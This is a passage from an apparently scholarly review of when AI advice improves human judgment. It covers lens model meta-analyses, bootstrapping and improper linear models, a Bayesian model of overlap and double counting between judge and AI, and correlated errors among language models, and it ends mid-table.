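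This result raises some doubt about whether feedback will make AI advice more useful. Berger and colleagues found better results in the few AI experiments that had a feedback condition. But telling people the right answer after each case may be a slow way to teach them how much weight the AI deserves, because one outcome in a noisy task reveals little about that weight. A radiologist who overrules the AI and turns out to be right may have been lucky. The lens model studies suggest giving people the weights directly, for example by telling them how accurate the AI is on each type of scan.

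In highly redundant environments, G × R_s averaged .46 where people had no chance to learn and .83 where they did. In environments with no redundancy, the averages were .72 and .73. This suggests that people may be able to learn to handle overlapping cues, but it needs more testing because each of the highly redundant groups contains only about a dozen environments.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

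The lens model also lets researchers replace a judge's answers with predictions from the regression that describes how the judge weights the cues. This is called bootstrapping. The regression contains only the judge's average weights, right or wrong, but it applies them the same way every time, so R_s is 1 and achievement is G × R_e, as with a judge who copies the AI.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, these models had an average achievement of .64, compared with .55 for the people they replaced. The models did better in every category of task and judge examined, though by only .01 for experts. Their advantage was larger when the task was predictable, the judge was inconsistent and C was small. In the typical study, then, people lost more through inconsistency than they gained from anything the linear model missed. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated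 it from the same cases used to fit the regressions, and they acknowledge that a real test needs new cases.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy judges lose to inconsistency and to bad weights. The best weights, applied with perfect consistency, would raise accuracy from .55 to .79, the mean R_e. Because the terms multiply, whichever fault is corrected second brings the larger gain. Removing the inconsistency first raises accuracy to .64, and correcting the weights then adds .15. Correcting the weights first, with R_s still at .80, raises accuracy to about .63, and perfect consistency then adds .16. An AI that improved only people's weights, or only their consistency, would therefore achieve about a third of the possible improvement.

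### Correcting for measurement error

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, examines how much noisy measurement distorts such averages. It covers 31 studies with 49 tasks and excludes any in which judges received feedback or could learn as they went. Its uncorrected mean achievement is only .39, partly because of this exclusion. The closest figure in the larger meta-analysis is .44, for people who had no chance to learn.

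An unreliable measure lowers any correlation that involves it. The standard remedy is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability (the correlation between two measurements of the same thing). Kaufmann and her co-authors corrected for unreliability in people's judgments and in many of the criteria, as well as for some other flaws in study design.

| | Corrected for sampling error only | Also corrected for measurement error |
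|---|---|---|
| r_a | .39 | .45 |
| G | .63 | .77 |
| R_s | .77 | .85 |
| R_e | .73 | .81 |
| G × R_e (the judge's model) | .46 | .62 |

*Overall means from the meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann.*

Every component rises. The increase in R_e is easy to accept because, if the test used to measure the "truth" is noisy, the raw correlation understates how well the cues predict the real quantity, and the judge didn't cause that noise.

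The increase in consistency is harder to interpret. When a physician gives two different answers to the same case, the correction treats the difference as measurement error and removes it. A corrected R_s of .85 therefore describes how consistent people would be without some of their own random variation. But that variation lowers accuracy, and it affects the answers patients receive.

The correction is more useful as a clue to what kind of inconsistency people have. In medicine, it raises R_s from .81 to .96. It would have changed R_s little if physicians had been following stable but nonlinear rules, so the large increase implies that random variation accounts for nearly all of the gap between the physicians and a linear model of them. That conclusion depends on the reliabilities used in the correction. Many medical studies did not report one, and for those Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann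 assumed .73, an average from other research. For education, psychology and the mixed category, they assumed .90, a deliberately high value.

They also conclude that earlier work underestimated the gain from replacing judges with models, which they put at .23 instead of .07. But the .23 compares the corrected value for models (.62) with the uncorrected value for judges (.39). Correcting both values gives a gain of .17, still more than double the uncorrected .07.

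The two meta-analyses agree that expertise made little difference overall. Experts and students had almost the same corrected achievement, .47 and .46. But achievement varied widely between fields. Before correction, expert psychologists averaged .10, mostly in predicting violence and detecting lies. Teachers predicting their pupils' test scores averaged .57, though that figure comes from one study.

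### The same judges with more information

Both meta-analyses compare different people on different tasks. Testing how extra information affects a judge requires having the same judge assess the same cases with and without it. Organisations often assume that more information improves judgment. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, notes that the US intelligence community spends heavily on collecting information and much less on improving analysis, and questions whether a lack of information is the main obstacle to accurate judgment.

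In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them working clinical psychologists, one man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and rated their confidence. Guessing would have got 20% right. The judges got 26% right after the first part and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Because the study used only one case, it can't show whether the judges weighed the material badly or the material contained few answers to the questions.

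*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) describes a study with more cases. From 88 items on past-performance charts, eight experienced horse-race handicappers chose the five they would most want to see, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They predicted a series of races using their five items and revised the predictions as they received the others. According to *Additional information*, a chapter of an online textbook, they picked 17% of the winners both with five items and with 40. Each race had ten horses, so chance would give 10%. The success rate they expected rose from 19% with five items, which was about correct, to 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40.

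Average accuracy stayed flat, but individual results varied. In a talk excerpted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic reports that with more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. The handicappers also ranked the horses in some races twice. Their two rankings differed more when they had more information, whether measured by changes in the predicted winner, changes anywhere in the top five or the total shift in ranks.

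In lens model terms, the handicappers became less consistent while the cues could only have become more predictive. If accuracy stayed level, the extra items may have had some value that the handicappers lost by using them erratically. This is the best direct evidence here that added information can harm judgment by making people weight cues inconsistently. But there were only eight handicappers, and Slovic was describing work still in progress. The handicappers also saw their favourite items first, so later ones were likely to add less. Each started from an earlier prediction, which may have discouraged large revisions.

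Extra information can make people less accurate as well as more confident. *Additional information* mentions an experiment by Hall and colleagues (2007) in which people predicted basketball games from performance statistics. Telling them the teams' names reduced their accuracy. A name may bring a team's reputation to mind, and people probably gave that too much weight relative to the statistics, which would be a fault of matching.

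Extra information does help people when it is accurate and tells them something new. O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1995), in *Does reliable information improve the accuracy of judgmental forecasts?*, asked people to forecast a series of numbers. Some received perfect or imperfect information about which way the series would move next, and a control group received none. People forecast better when the information was more accurate. But they didn't use all of it and did worse than simple statistical models, which resembles the usual result with AI advice.

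### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasting suits this research because forecasters work with many cues and soon learn what happened. It was also among the first professions to receive large amounts of computer-processed information. Stewart, Heideman and colleagues (1992), in *Effects of improved information on the components of skill in weather forecasting*, allowed that better information might affect each component of skill differently. A National Science Foundation grant summary (1991) describes four planned studies of the gap between how well forecasters should be able to use additional information and how well they do use it. The plan was to vary the amount of information and test separately how reliably forecasters read the data and how reliably they combined what they had read.

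That distinction mattered in research on microbursts, sudden downdrafts that can bring down an aircraft. *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) reports two studies of expert forecasters. In the first, the researchers supplied exact values for the warning signs, and the forecasters agreed only modestly on the probability of a microburst. In the second, the forecasters watched storms develop, much as they would at work, and judged the warning signs themselves. Agreement was even lower, and it was close to zero on the sign they considered most important.

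The forecasters saw much the same things in the raw radar data but disagreed about what those things implied. As more information about a storm came in, their forecasts showed some tendency to converge, and half of the forecasters gave more extreme probabilities. The summaries of these studies give no accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether the later information justified the greater agreement and certainty. Handicappers given more items of information also became more certain, but they were right no more often.

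### Why temperature forecasts are so accurate

*The importance of the task in analyzing expert judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) is the strongest counterexample to the idea that people judge poorly when given many cues. Two expert forecasters and two students predicted temperature and precipitation over roughly 150 to 180 days. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* reports that their forecasts correlated .96 with actual maximum temperatures, using 12 cues, and .96 with actual minimum temperatures, using 13. For precipitation, with 24 cues, the correlation was .74 for forecasts 12 hours ahead and .71 for 24 hours ahead.

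The same four people made all of these forecasts, so general talent can't explain the difference between temperature and precipitation. The most likely cause is the task, because precipitation is harder to predict from any set of cues, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If C is close to zero, an achievement of .96 for temperature requires G, R_s and R_e all to be at least .96, so the cues must have predicted temperature almost perfectly and the forecasters must have used them in almost the best way. Precipitation also came with about twice as many cues, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the number of cues played a part.

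Predictability may also help people by making them more consistent. In Karelaia and Hogarth's field studies, but not their laboratory studies, people were more consistent in more predictable environments (a correlation of .52). When the cues nearly determine the answer, an experienced judge has less room to vary. Temperature forecasters also find out within a day how many degrees off they were, and can compare the error with the cues they used. Their cues probably overlap a good deal, and learning seemed to help most when cues overlapped. In environments with highly redundant cues, achievement averaged .61 in the field and .36 in the laboratory. However, these averages include the weather study, and the laboratory figure comes from just seven environments.

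The figure of .96 is also partly due to how widely temperatures can vary over 170 days. Across a period that long, anyone who knows the season and yesterday's temperature can make forecasts that correlate well with the outcome. The correlation might be lower for the same forecasts within a single week in July. Knowing the season and the previous day's weather helps less with forecasting precipitation.

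The Hodgkin's disease study mentioned earlier (Einhorn, 1972) is at the other extreme. Its three pathologists had nine cues, fewer than the temperature forecasters, and their ratings of 193 slides had almost exactly zero correlation with how long the patients lived. Survival takes months or years to observe and depends on much that a slide doesn't show, so pathologists have little opportunity to learn how well each feature predicts it.

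## When the AI repeats what the judge already knows

Overlap between the AI's advice and the judge's own evidence limits what the advice can add, even for a perfect reasoner. It can also lead ordinary people to count the same evidence twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a medical example that shows how badly double counting could mislead a physician. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the physician and the AI draw on separate evidence, flags from both raise it to 83%. But if the AI only repeats the physician's reading, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A physician who mistakes the AI for a separate source will believe the probability is 83%.

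### What correlated sources are worth

The limit on what dependent sources can add was known long before AI advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that estimate the same quantity with errors that may correlate. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all n sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. They are then worth

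n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources, a formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Averaging shrinks the errors that each source makes on its own but leaves the shared error untouched, so the number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows. With ρ = .5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth fewer than two. With ρ = .8, the ceiling is 1.25.

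The correlation in this formula is between errors, not answers. Two accurate radiologists agree on most scans because both are right, so their agreement doesn't show that their errors overlap.

### A model of overlap

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, covers a judge and an AI of different accuracy. The judge estimates a quantity Y, such as the severity of an illness, and the loss is the average squared error. Precision is one divided by the variance of an error, so higher precision means greater accuracy. The model has four parameters:

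- τ_0 is the precision of the starting point, the estimate anyone would make from base rates before seeing the case.
- τ_H is the precision of the judge's own evidence, H.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's estimate, A.
- λ, the overlap coefficient, is the share of the AI's information that the judge already has.

The model treats the available evidence as a large collection of small, equally informative cues. The judge has some of them and the AI has some. H is the average of the judge's cues, and A is the average of the AI's. λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the judge also has. Statistically, it is the covariance of the errors in H and A divided by the variance of the error in H.

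An unaided judge has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H). An ideal reasoner who also sees the AI's estimate gains only the precision of the part of A that H doesn't already predict:

τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

The marginal value of the AI is how much its advice reduces the loss, 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) − 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ̃). This value rises with the AI's precision and falls as the AI's information overlaps more with the judge's. It also falls as the judge's own precision rises, so the same advice helps an expert less.

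Suppose τ_0 = τ_H = 1, τ_A = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. The AI is half as precise as the judge's own evidence, and the judge already knows 80% of the AI's information. Without the AI, the judge's loss is 0.500. The formula gives τ̃ = 0.04/1.36, or about 0.029, so ideal use of the AI lowers the loss only to 0.493.

The AI has more new information than this suggests. A fifth of its cues are new to the judge, and on their own they have a precision of 0.1. If the AI reported them separately, the loss would fall to 0.476, an improvement more than three times as large. But the AI reports a single number that averages the new cues with the old ones, and even an ideal reasoner can't fully separate the two.

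### The cost of double counting

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they rest on shared evidence. In the model, the judge who makes this mistake does everything else correctly. This judge knows the base rate and the precision of each source, and weights each one by its precision. With T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, the loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the loss the judge would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. In the example, T is 2.5 and the loss is 0.400 + 0.128 = 0.528. This is higher than the loss with no advice, although the judge could have used the advice to reduce the loss slightly.

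| Judge | Weight on the AI's estimate | Error the judge expects | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| With AI, ideal use | 0.07 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| With AI, double counting | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.528 |

*Calculated from the model with τ_0 = τ_H = 1, τ_A = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. Errors are average squared errors.*

The judge who double counts also becomes more confident but less accurate. The judge expects the average squared error to fall by a fifth, but it rises by about 6%. The horse-race handicappers who received more information showed a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, though nobody measured how much the extra items overlapped.

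In the example, about four-fifths of the harm is conditional bias, the penalty in the skill score described earlier for answers that vary too much. Counting the same evidence twice pulls the judge's answers too far from the base rate but hardly changes their correlation with the truth, which falls from .707 to .703. A lens model study that reported only this correlation, called achievement (r_a), would not show most of the harm.

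More generally, the change in performance is the marginal value of the AI minus the loss from combining the information badly. Here that is 0.007 − 0.035 = −0.028. The marginal value cannot be negative, because an ideal reasoner has no such loss and could always ignore the AI. In this model, therefore, overlap makes the benefit small, but performance falls only if the judge also combines the two sources badly.

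### Thresholds for harm and complementarity

If less than half of the AI's information is old (λ < 1/2), advice helps even a judge who double counts. If more than half is old, advice makes this judge worse whenever the AI is too weak:

τ_A < (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

Better AI can therefore repair the harm, but by then the AI alone may be the better choice. The AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). It beats the double-counting judge when 2λτ_A(τ_0 + τ_A) exceeds τ_H(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A), and it beats the unaided judge when τ_A exceeds τ_H. Complementarity needs an AI strong enough to help the judge and too weak to outperform the judge it is helping. Such an AI can exist only if

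λ < 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H))

With τ_0 = τ_H = 1, the right-hand side is 0.75.

| Overlap (λ) | Judge alone is best | Judge with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | τ_A below 2.19 | τ_A above 2.19 |
| 0.6 | τ_A below 0.40 | τ_A from 0.40 to 1.21 | τ_A above 1.21 |
| 0.8 | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

*Calculated from the model for a judge who double counts, with τ_0 = τ_H = 1.*

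With an overlap of 0.3, keeping the judge involved improves the result until the AI is more than twice as precise as the judge's own evidence. With an overlap of 0.8, the pair never does best, however accurate the AI is. An ideal reasoner would do best with the AI in every row, because the judge still has some evidence that the AI lacks.

### When the judge doesn't know the overlap

The ideal reasoner in the model knows how accurate the AI is and how far its errors overlap with the judge's. A radiologist using a new system rarely knows either. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a rational judge can do without knowing how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the judge's or tend to go in the opposite direction, a judge who assumes only that the estimates track the truth to some minimum degree can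 use the advice in a cautious way that is sure to help on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, that guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate human, so a rational judge may have good reason to ignore advice even when it contains new information.

Byun and Wilder also compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. For the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the human and model errors had a correlation of .22. If the forecasts fit the overlap model, that correlation and the sizes of the errors imply a λ of roughly 0.36, below the level at which weak advice starts to do harm. On questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, the correlation was .96. That figure deserves little weight, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of .51, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score .25.

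They then tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. On the survey experiments, asking for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation between the model's errors and people's from .22 to −.34. The squared error of the model's own forecasts rose from .0285 to .0351, but the error of the cautious combination of human and model fell from .0051 to .0049. Though tiny, this gain shows that advice can become more useful while becoming less accurate. Most of the other prompts left the errors positively correlated.

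### Whether people double count

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argued that people feel confident when their inputs agree, even though inputs agree most readily when they are redundant. Their participants were more confident when predicting students' grades from two test scores that correlated with each other than from two that did not. But if the tests are equally predictive individually, the uncorrelated pair predicts grades better. When two tests each correlate .40 with grades, their combined scores correlate .57 with grades if the tests are uncorrelated, but only .42 if the tests correlate .80 with each other.

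People sometimes seek out redundant estimates on purpose because they misunderstand how errors cancel out. Soll (1999), in *Intuitive Theories of Information*, found that many people correctly believed that consulting different sources cancels out bias, but wrongly believed that random measurement error cancels out only when the same source is consulted repeatedly. Some participants reasoned correctly, and others disliked averaging different sources at all.

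Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, tested how agreement affects people who already have an opinion. Participants estimated the calories in foods, saw other people's estimates and revised their own. Some saw estimates drawn at random, and others saw estimates chosen for being close to their first answer. Seeing the chosen estimates made people more confident, but their revised answers were less accurate than those of people who saw random ones. The chosen estimates resemble advice from a high-overlap AI, which tends to agree with the judge whether or not the judge is right.

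The most precise measurements come from economics. In the main experiment of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), people estimated an unknown number from four computer-generated signals. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw the first signal and its average with each of the other three, so every number they saw included the first signal. Suppose the signals are 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a mean of 25. The second group sees 10, 15, 20 and 25. Someone who works out the original signals can answer 25, but someone who averages the numbers shown answers 17.5.

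Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for ignoring the correlation completely. The median was .68 with correlated messages and .05 with uncorrelated ones. In the example, a score of .68 means an answer of about 20. Higher payments lowered the median only to .65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero, so many people can avoid double counting when the structure is easy to see. Individual scores varied widely in every version with correlated messages.

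Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. Correlation neglect alone could not cause the undervaluing, but they show that it can if people also believe that signals are more precise than they are. People may therefore give too much weight to an AI that repeats what they already know and too little to one that adds new information.

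Distrust can also cancel out double counting. In the worked example, if the judge still ignores the overlap but treats the AI's precision as 0.25 instead of its true 0.5, the loss falls from 0.528 to 0.499 and the harm disappears. Discounting an AI's advice more than its accuracy seems to justify may therefore be sensible when overlap is high, even if the judge does it for the wrong reason. Training people to trust an accurate AI more could make their judgments worse, unless they also learn how much its advice overlaps with what they already know.

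Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's laboratory tasks knew how the messages were related, so they could in principle work out the right answer. Someone using an AI usually doesn't know which evidence produced its estimate, so double counting may be harder to avoid. The lens model studies offer only moderate evidence that redundant cues make people worse at weighting information, but an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues found signs of correlation neglect with real AI predictions.

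### Several AI opinions

A judge who worries about relying on one AI might consult several. If they agree, the judge will feel more certain, but their agreement is weak evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of .39. At that level, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could raise that number only to about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the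 correlation to .46.

Ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the same kinds of task. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the human majority also defined the correct answers.

Other tests also show that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of questions.

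Random picking is a low baseline for these comparisons. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, so people who get a question wrong would probably cluster on the same option too. The figures show that a wrong answer can easily win a vote, but not how much of the agreement comes from the models' shared training and how much from the questions.

Forecasting has a similar difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of .77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the paper measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will both be off by 30 points if it happens and by 70 if it doesn't, so their errors correlate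 perfectly. Part of the .77 therefore reflects the unpredictability of the events rather than faults the models share.

Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. For two models that both judge whether claims are true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2))

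where p_1 and p_2 are the shares that each one accepts alone. If both accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of .36 the figure is 9.8%, and with .26 it is 8.2%. Reducing each model's own error rate from 20% to 18% would achieve nearly as much as that fall in correlation.

Their measurements on 15 open-weight models support this. They used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from .36 to .26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. A second model's accuracy may matter more than whether it comes from a different developer.

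Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or choice among the models' answers could have produced a correct answer to those problems. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

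### Whether overlap stays the same as AI improves

The overlap model treats λ as a property of a field, not of a particular AI. It assumes that AIs draw cues from a fixed pool, some of which the judge already has, and that a better AI draws a larger random sample. The judge already has about the same share of the cues in each sample, so λ stays roughly constant as τ_A rises. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* allows that λ can change if the pool grows, for example through new sensors, or if people change what they look at.

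In the model, overlap can't stay high as the AI becomes more precise relative to the judge. The cues they share can't outnumber the judge's own, so λ can be no higher than τ_H/τ_A. Once the AI is twice as precise as the judge's evidence, at least half of the AI's evidence must be new to the judge, and advice can no longer leave a double-counting judge worse off than before. Harm from double counting is therefore mainly a risk when the AI is less precise than the judge or not much more precise.

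The fixed pool also weakens the paper's conclusion that leaving the decision to the AI becomes inevitable as AI improves. Suppose a judge has τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and the AI can't access half of the judge's evidence, such as how a patient walks into the room. If λ is 0.5, the other half of the judge's evidence makes up half of the AI's pool, so the AI's precision can't exceed 1. At a precision of 1, the judge with AI has a loss of 0.444 even when the judge double counts the shared evidence, while the judge alone and the AI alone each have a loss of 0.500. The AI would need a precision of 1.41 to do better alone than the judge with AI, which is above the pool's limit.

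The best test of whether real overlap is stable would compare the same people's judgments of the same cases with those of successive generations of AI. The nearest evidence compares models with one another. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for who developed them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

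The model would predict this for two AIs, though it seems to contradict the assumption of stable overlap. If each AI draws cues at random from the same pool, the share of cues they have in common equals the share of the pool that each has drawn, which grows as both improve. Their overlap with a human who isn't changing would stay the same. Growing similarity between AIs therefore makes a second AI less useful as a check on the first, but it doesn't show that either has become more like its users.

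The assumption of random draws is less secure. Language models learn largely from text that people have written, so they may first pick up the cues that people most often write down. Overlap with experts would then start high and fall as models learned from other sources, such as recorded outcomes. Overlap could also rise if people consult an AI before forming what they regard as their own opinion. Spiro looked for such an influence in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would have forecast, but both also got closer to the truth, which explained the movement. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

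## When the same evidence gets different weights from case to case

Even when an AI's advice contains new information, a person gets its full value only by weighing it consistently from case to case. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, listed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons a clinician judges the same case differently at different times. This random variation is unrelated to the truth, so it can only lower accuracy.

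Suppose a judge's weights are right on average but vary at random around those averages. Matching (G) is then 1. The variation adds an error to each answer that has nothing to do with the criterion, so the unmodeled component (C) is 0, and the lens model equation reduces to

r_a = R_e × R_s

Any shortfall in consistency (R_s) therefore lowers achievement by the same proportion, however good the average weights are. If the cues are standardized and uncorrelated, deserve equal weights, and get weights that vary independently,

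R_s² = 1 / (1 + q²)

where q is the standard deviation of each weight divided by its average. The average R_s in the lens model studies was .80, which takes a q of .75. A cue that deserves a weight of .40 would then get less than .10 or more than .70 in about a third of cases. Misread cues and careless answers also lower R_s, so real weights probably vary less than this.

### Noise or a nonlinear rule

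*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes R_s as the reliability of judgments, but a stable nonlinear rule also lowers R_s. Having a judge answer the same cases on two occasions shows how much of a low R_s is noise. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the test-retest reliability. If the noise on each occasion is independent, this correlation equals the repeatable share of the variance in the answers, while R_s² is the share that a linear model explains. The difference comes from something stable that the model misses, such as a nonlinear rule or private knowledge. With an R_s of .80, the linear share is .64. If the reliability were also .64, the remaining 36% of the variance would be noise. If it were .90, 26% would be stable but unmodeled and 10% would be noise.

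Ashton (2000) reviewed studies that gave professionals the same cases twice, mostly in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average reliability differed between these fields, and between cases repeated within one session and cases repeated days or months later. Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". People may remember their answer from an hour ago, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Over several months, they may change how they weigh the evidence for good reasons, and the study would then make them look more erratic than they are.

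Weights can also shift with the setting. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016) compared nurses' weights for the same 25 patients on paper and on a patient simulator. Experienced nurses gave more weight to respiration rate on the simulator than on paper, while students weighted it about the same in both. A nurse could be perfectly consistent within each format and still weight the same vital sign differently on the ward, which repeated cases on paper would not reveal.

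### Models of 29 clinicians

Goldberg's study is the classic test of replacing judges with linear models of themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Clinicians of the time believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which should have put a linear model at a disadvantage because it only computes a weighted sum.

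Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scores and used the predictions in place of the ratings. Building these models requires no diagnoses, so the method can work even when the correct diagnoses are unknown. The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of 29 cases, though average accuracy rose only from .28 to .31. Models built on only 86 profiles and tested on the other 775 were still more accurate 72% of the time.

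Rearranging Goldberg's algebra shows when a judge should lose to the model. The model wins if

C < G R_e / √(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s))

For the typical psychologist, G was .68, R_e was .46 and R_s was .77. These values put the threshold for C at about .13, but the actual C was .08. With the average values from the lens model studies, the threshold is .35, and C averaged only .05.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did slightly better than its own model (.35 against .33). Averaging removed much of the noise, so R_s rose to .89 and the threshold fell to .09. C rose to .13, which put it above the threshold. The psychologists evidently shared some valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses and that noise had hidden in their individual ratings. A later reanalysis of the same data, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, found that models using the scatter among a patient's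 scores fitted the judgments better than the linear model did, so some of what looked like inconsistency was probably the psychologists following a rule.

The same problem was central to a dispute over bankers' predictions. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and linear models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. Some of the ratios had very skewed distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers whose judgments they modeled.

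### Random and equal weights

A model of a judge might predict better than the judge because it captures good weights or because it applies the same reasonable weights every time. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan tested this by replacing the judges' weights with weights of random size. They chose the sign of each weight in advance, so that a cue that should raise the prediction did so. They built 10,000 such models for each of five tasks. The table gives the results as reported in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

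| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

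*Correlations with the criterion. The first three columns are averages. The best weights come from the same data used to test them.*

Random weights did about as well as models of the judges or better, except on the ellipses, where they only matched the judges themselves. Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time. In both grade tasks and the faculty ratings, equal weights also beat regression weights tested on new cases. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to estimate weights well.

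Crude weights do well because predictions change little when weights change, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If two uncorrelated cues deserve weights of 2 and 1 and someone reverses them, the resulting predictions still correlate .80 with the best ones, or .93 if the cues correlate .50. In the average lens model task, people's judgments correlated .55 with the outcome, while the best weights would have achieved .79. A fixed rule is more accurate than people if its predictions correlate more than .70 with the best ones, so even the reversed weights would do better. But if the weights for the uncorrelated cues are the right size and the weaker cue has the wrong sign, the correlation is only .60, and the rule would do worse than people. Random weights therefore still depend on someone knowing which cues matter and in which direction. Dawes argues that experts are good at identifying this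 but bad at combining the cues.

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the test on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had combined ratings on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, into an overall rating of each candidate. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of job performance. Yu and Kuncel simulated two kinds of random weighting 10,000 times each. One used the same weights for every candidate, and the other drew new weights for each candidate.

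| | Company A (231) | Company B, sample 1 (195) | Company B, sample 2 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .17 | .16 | .13 |
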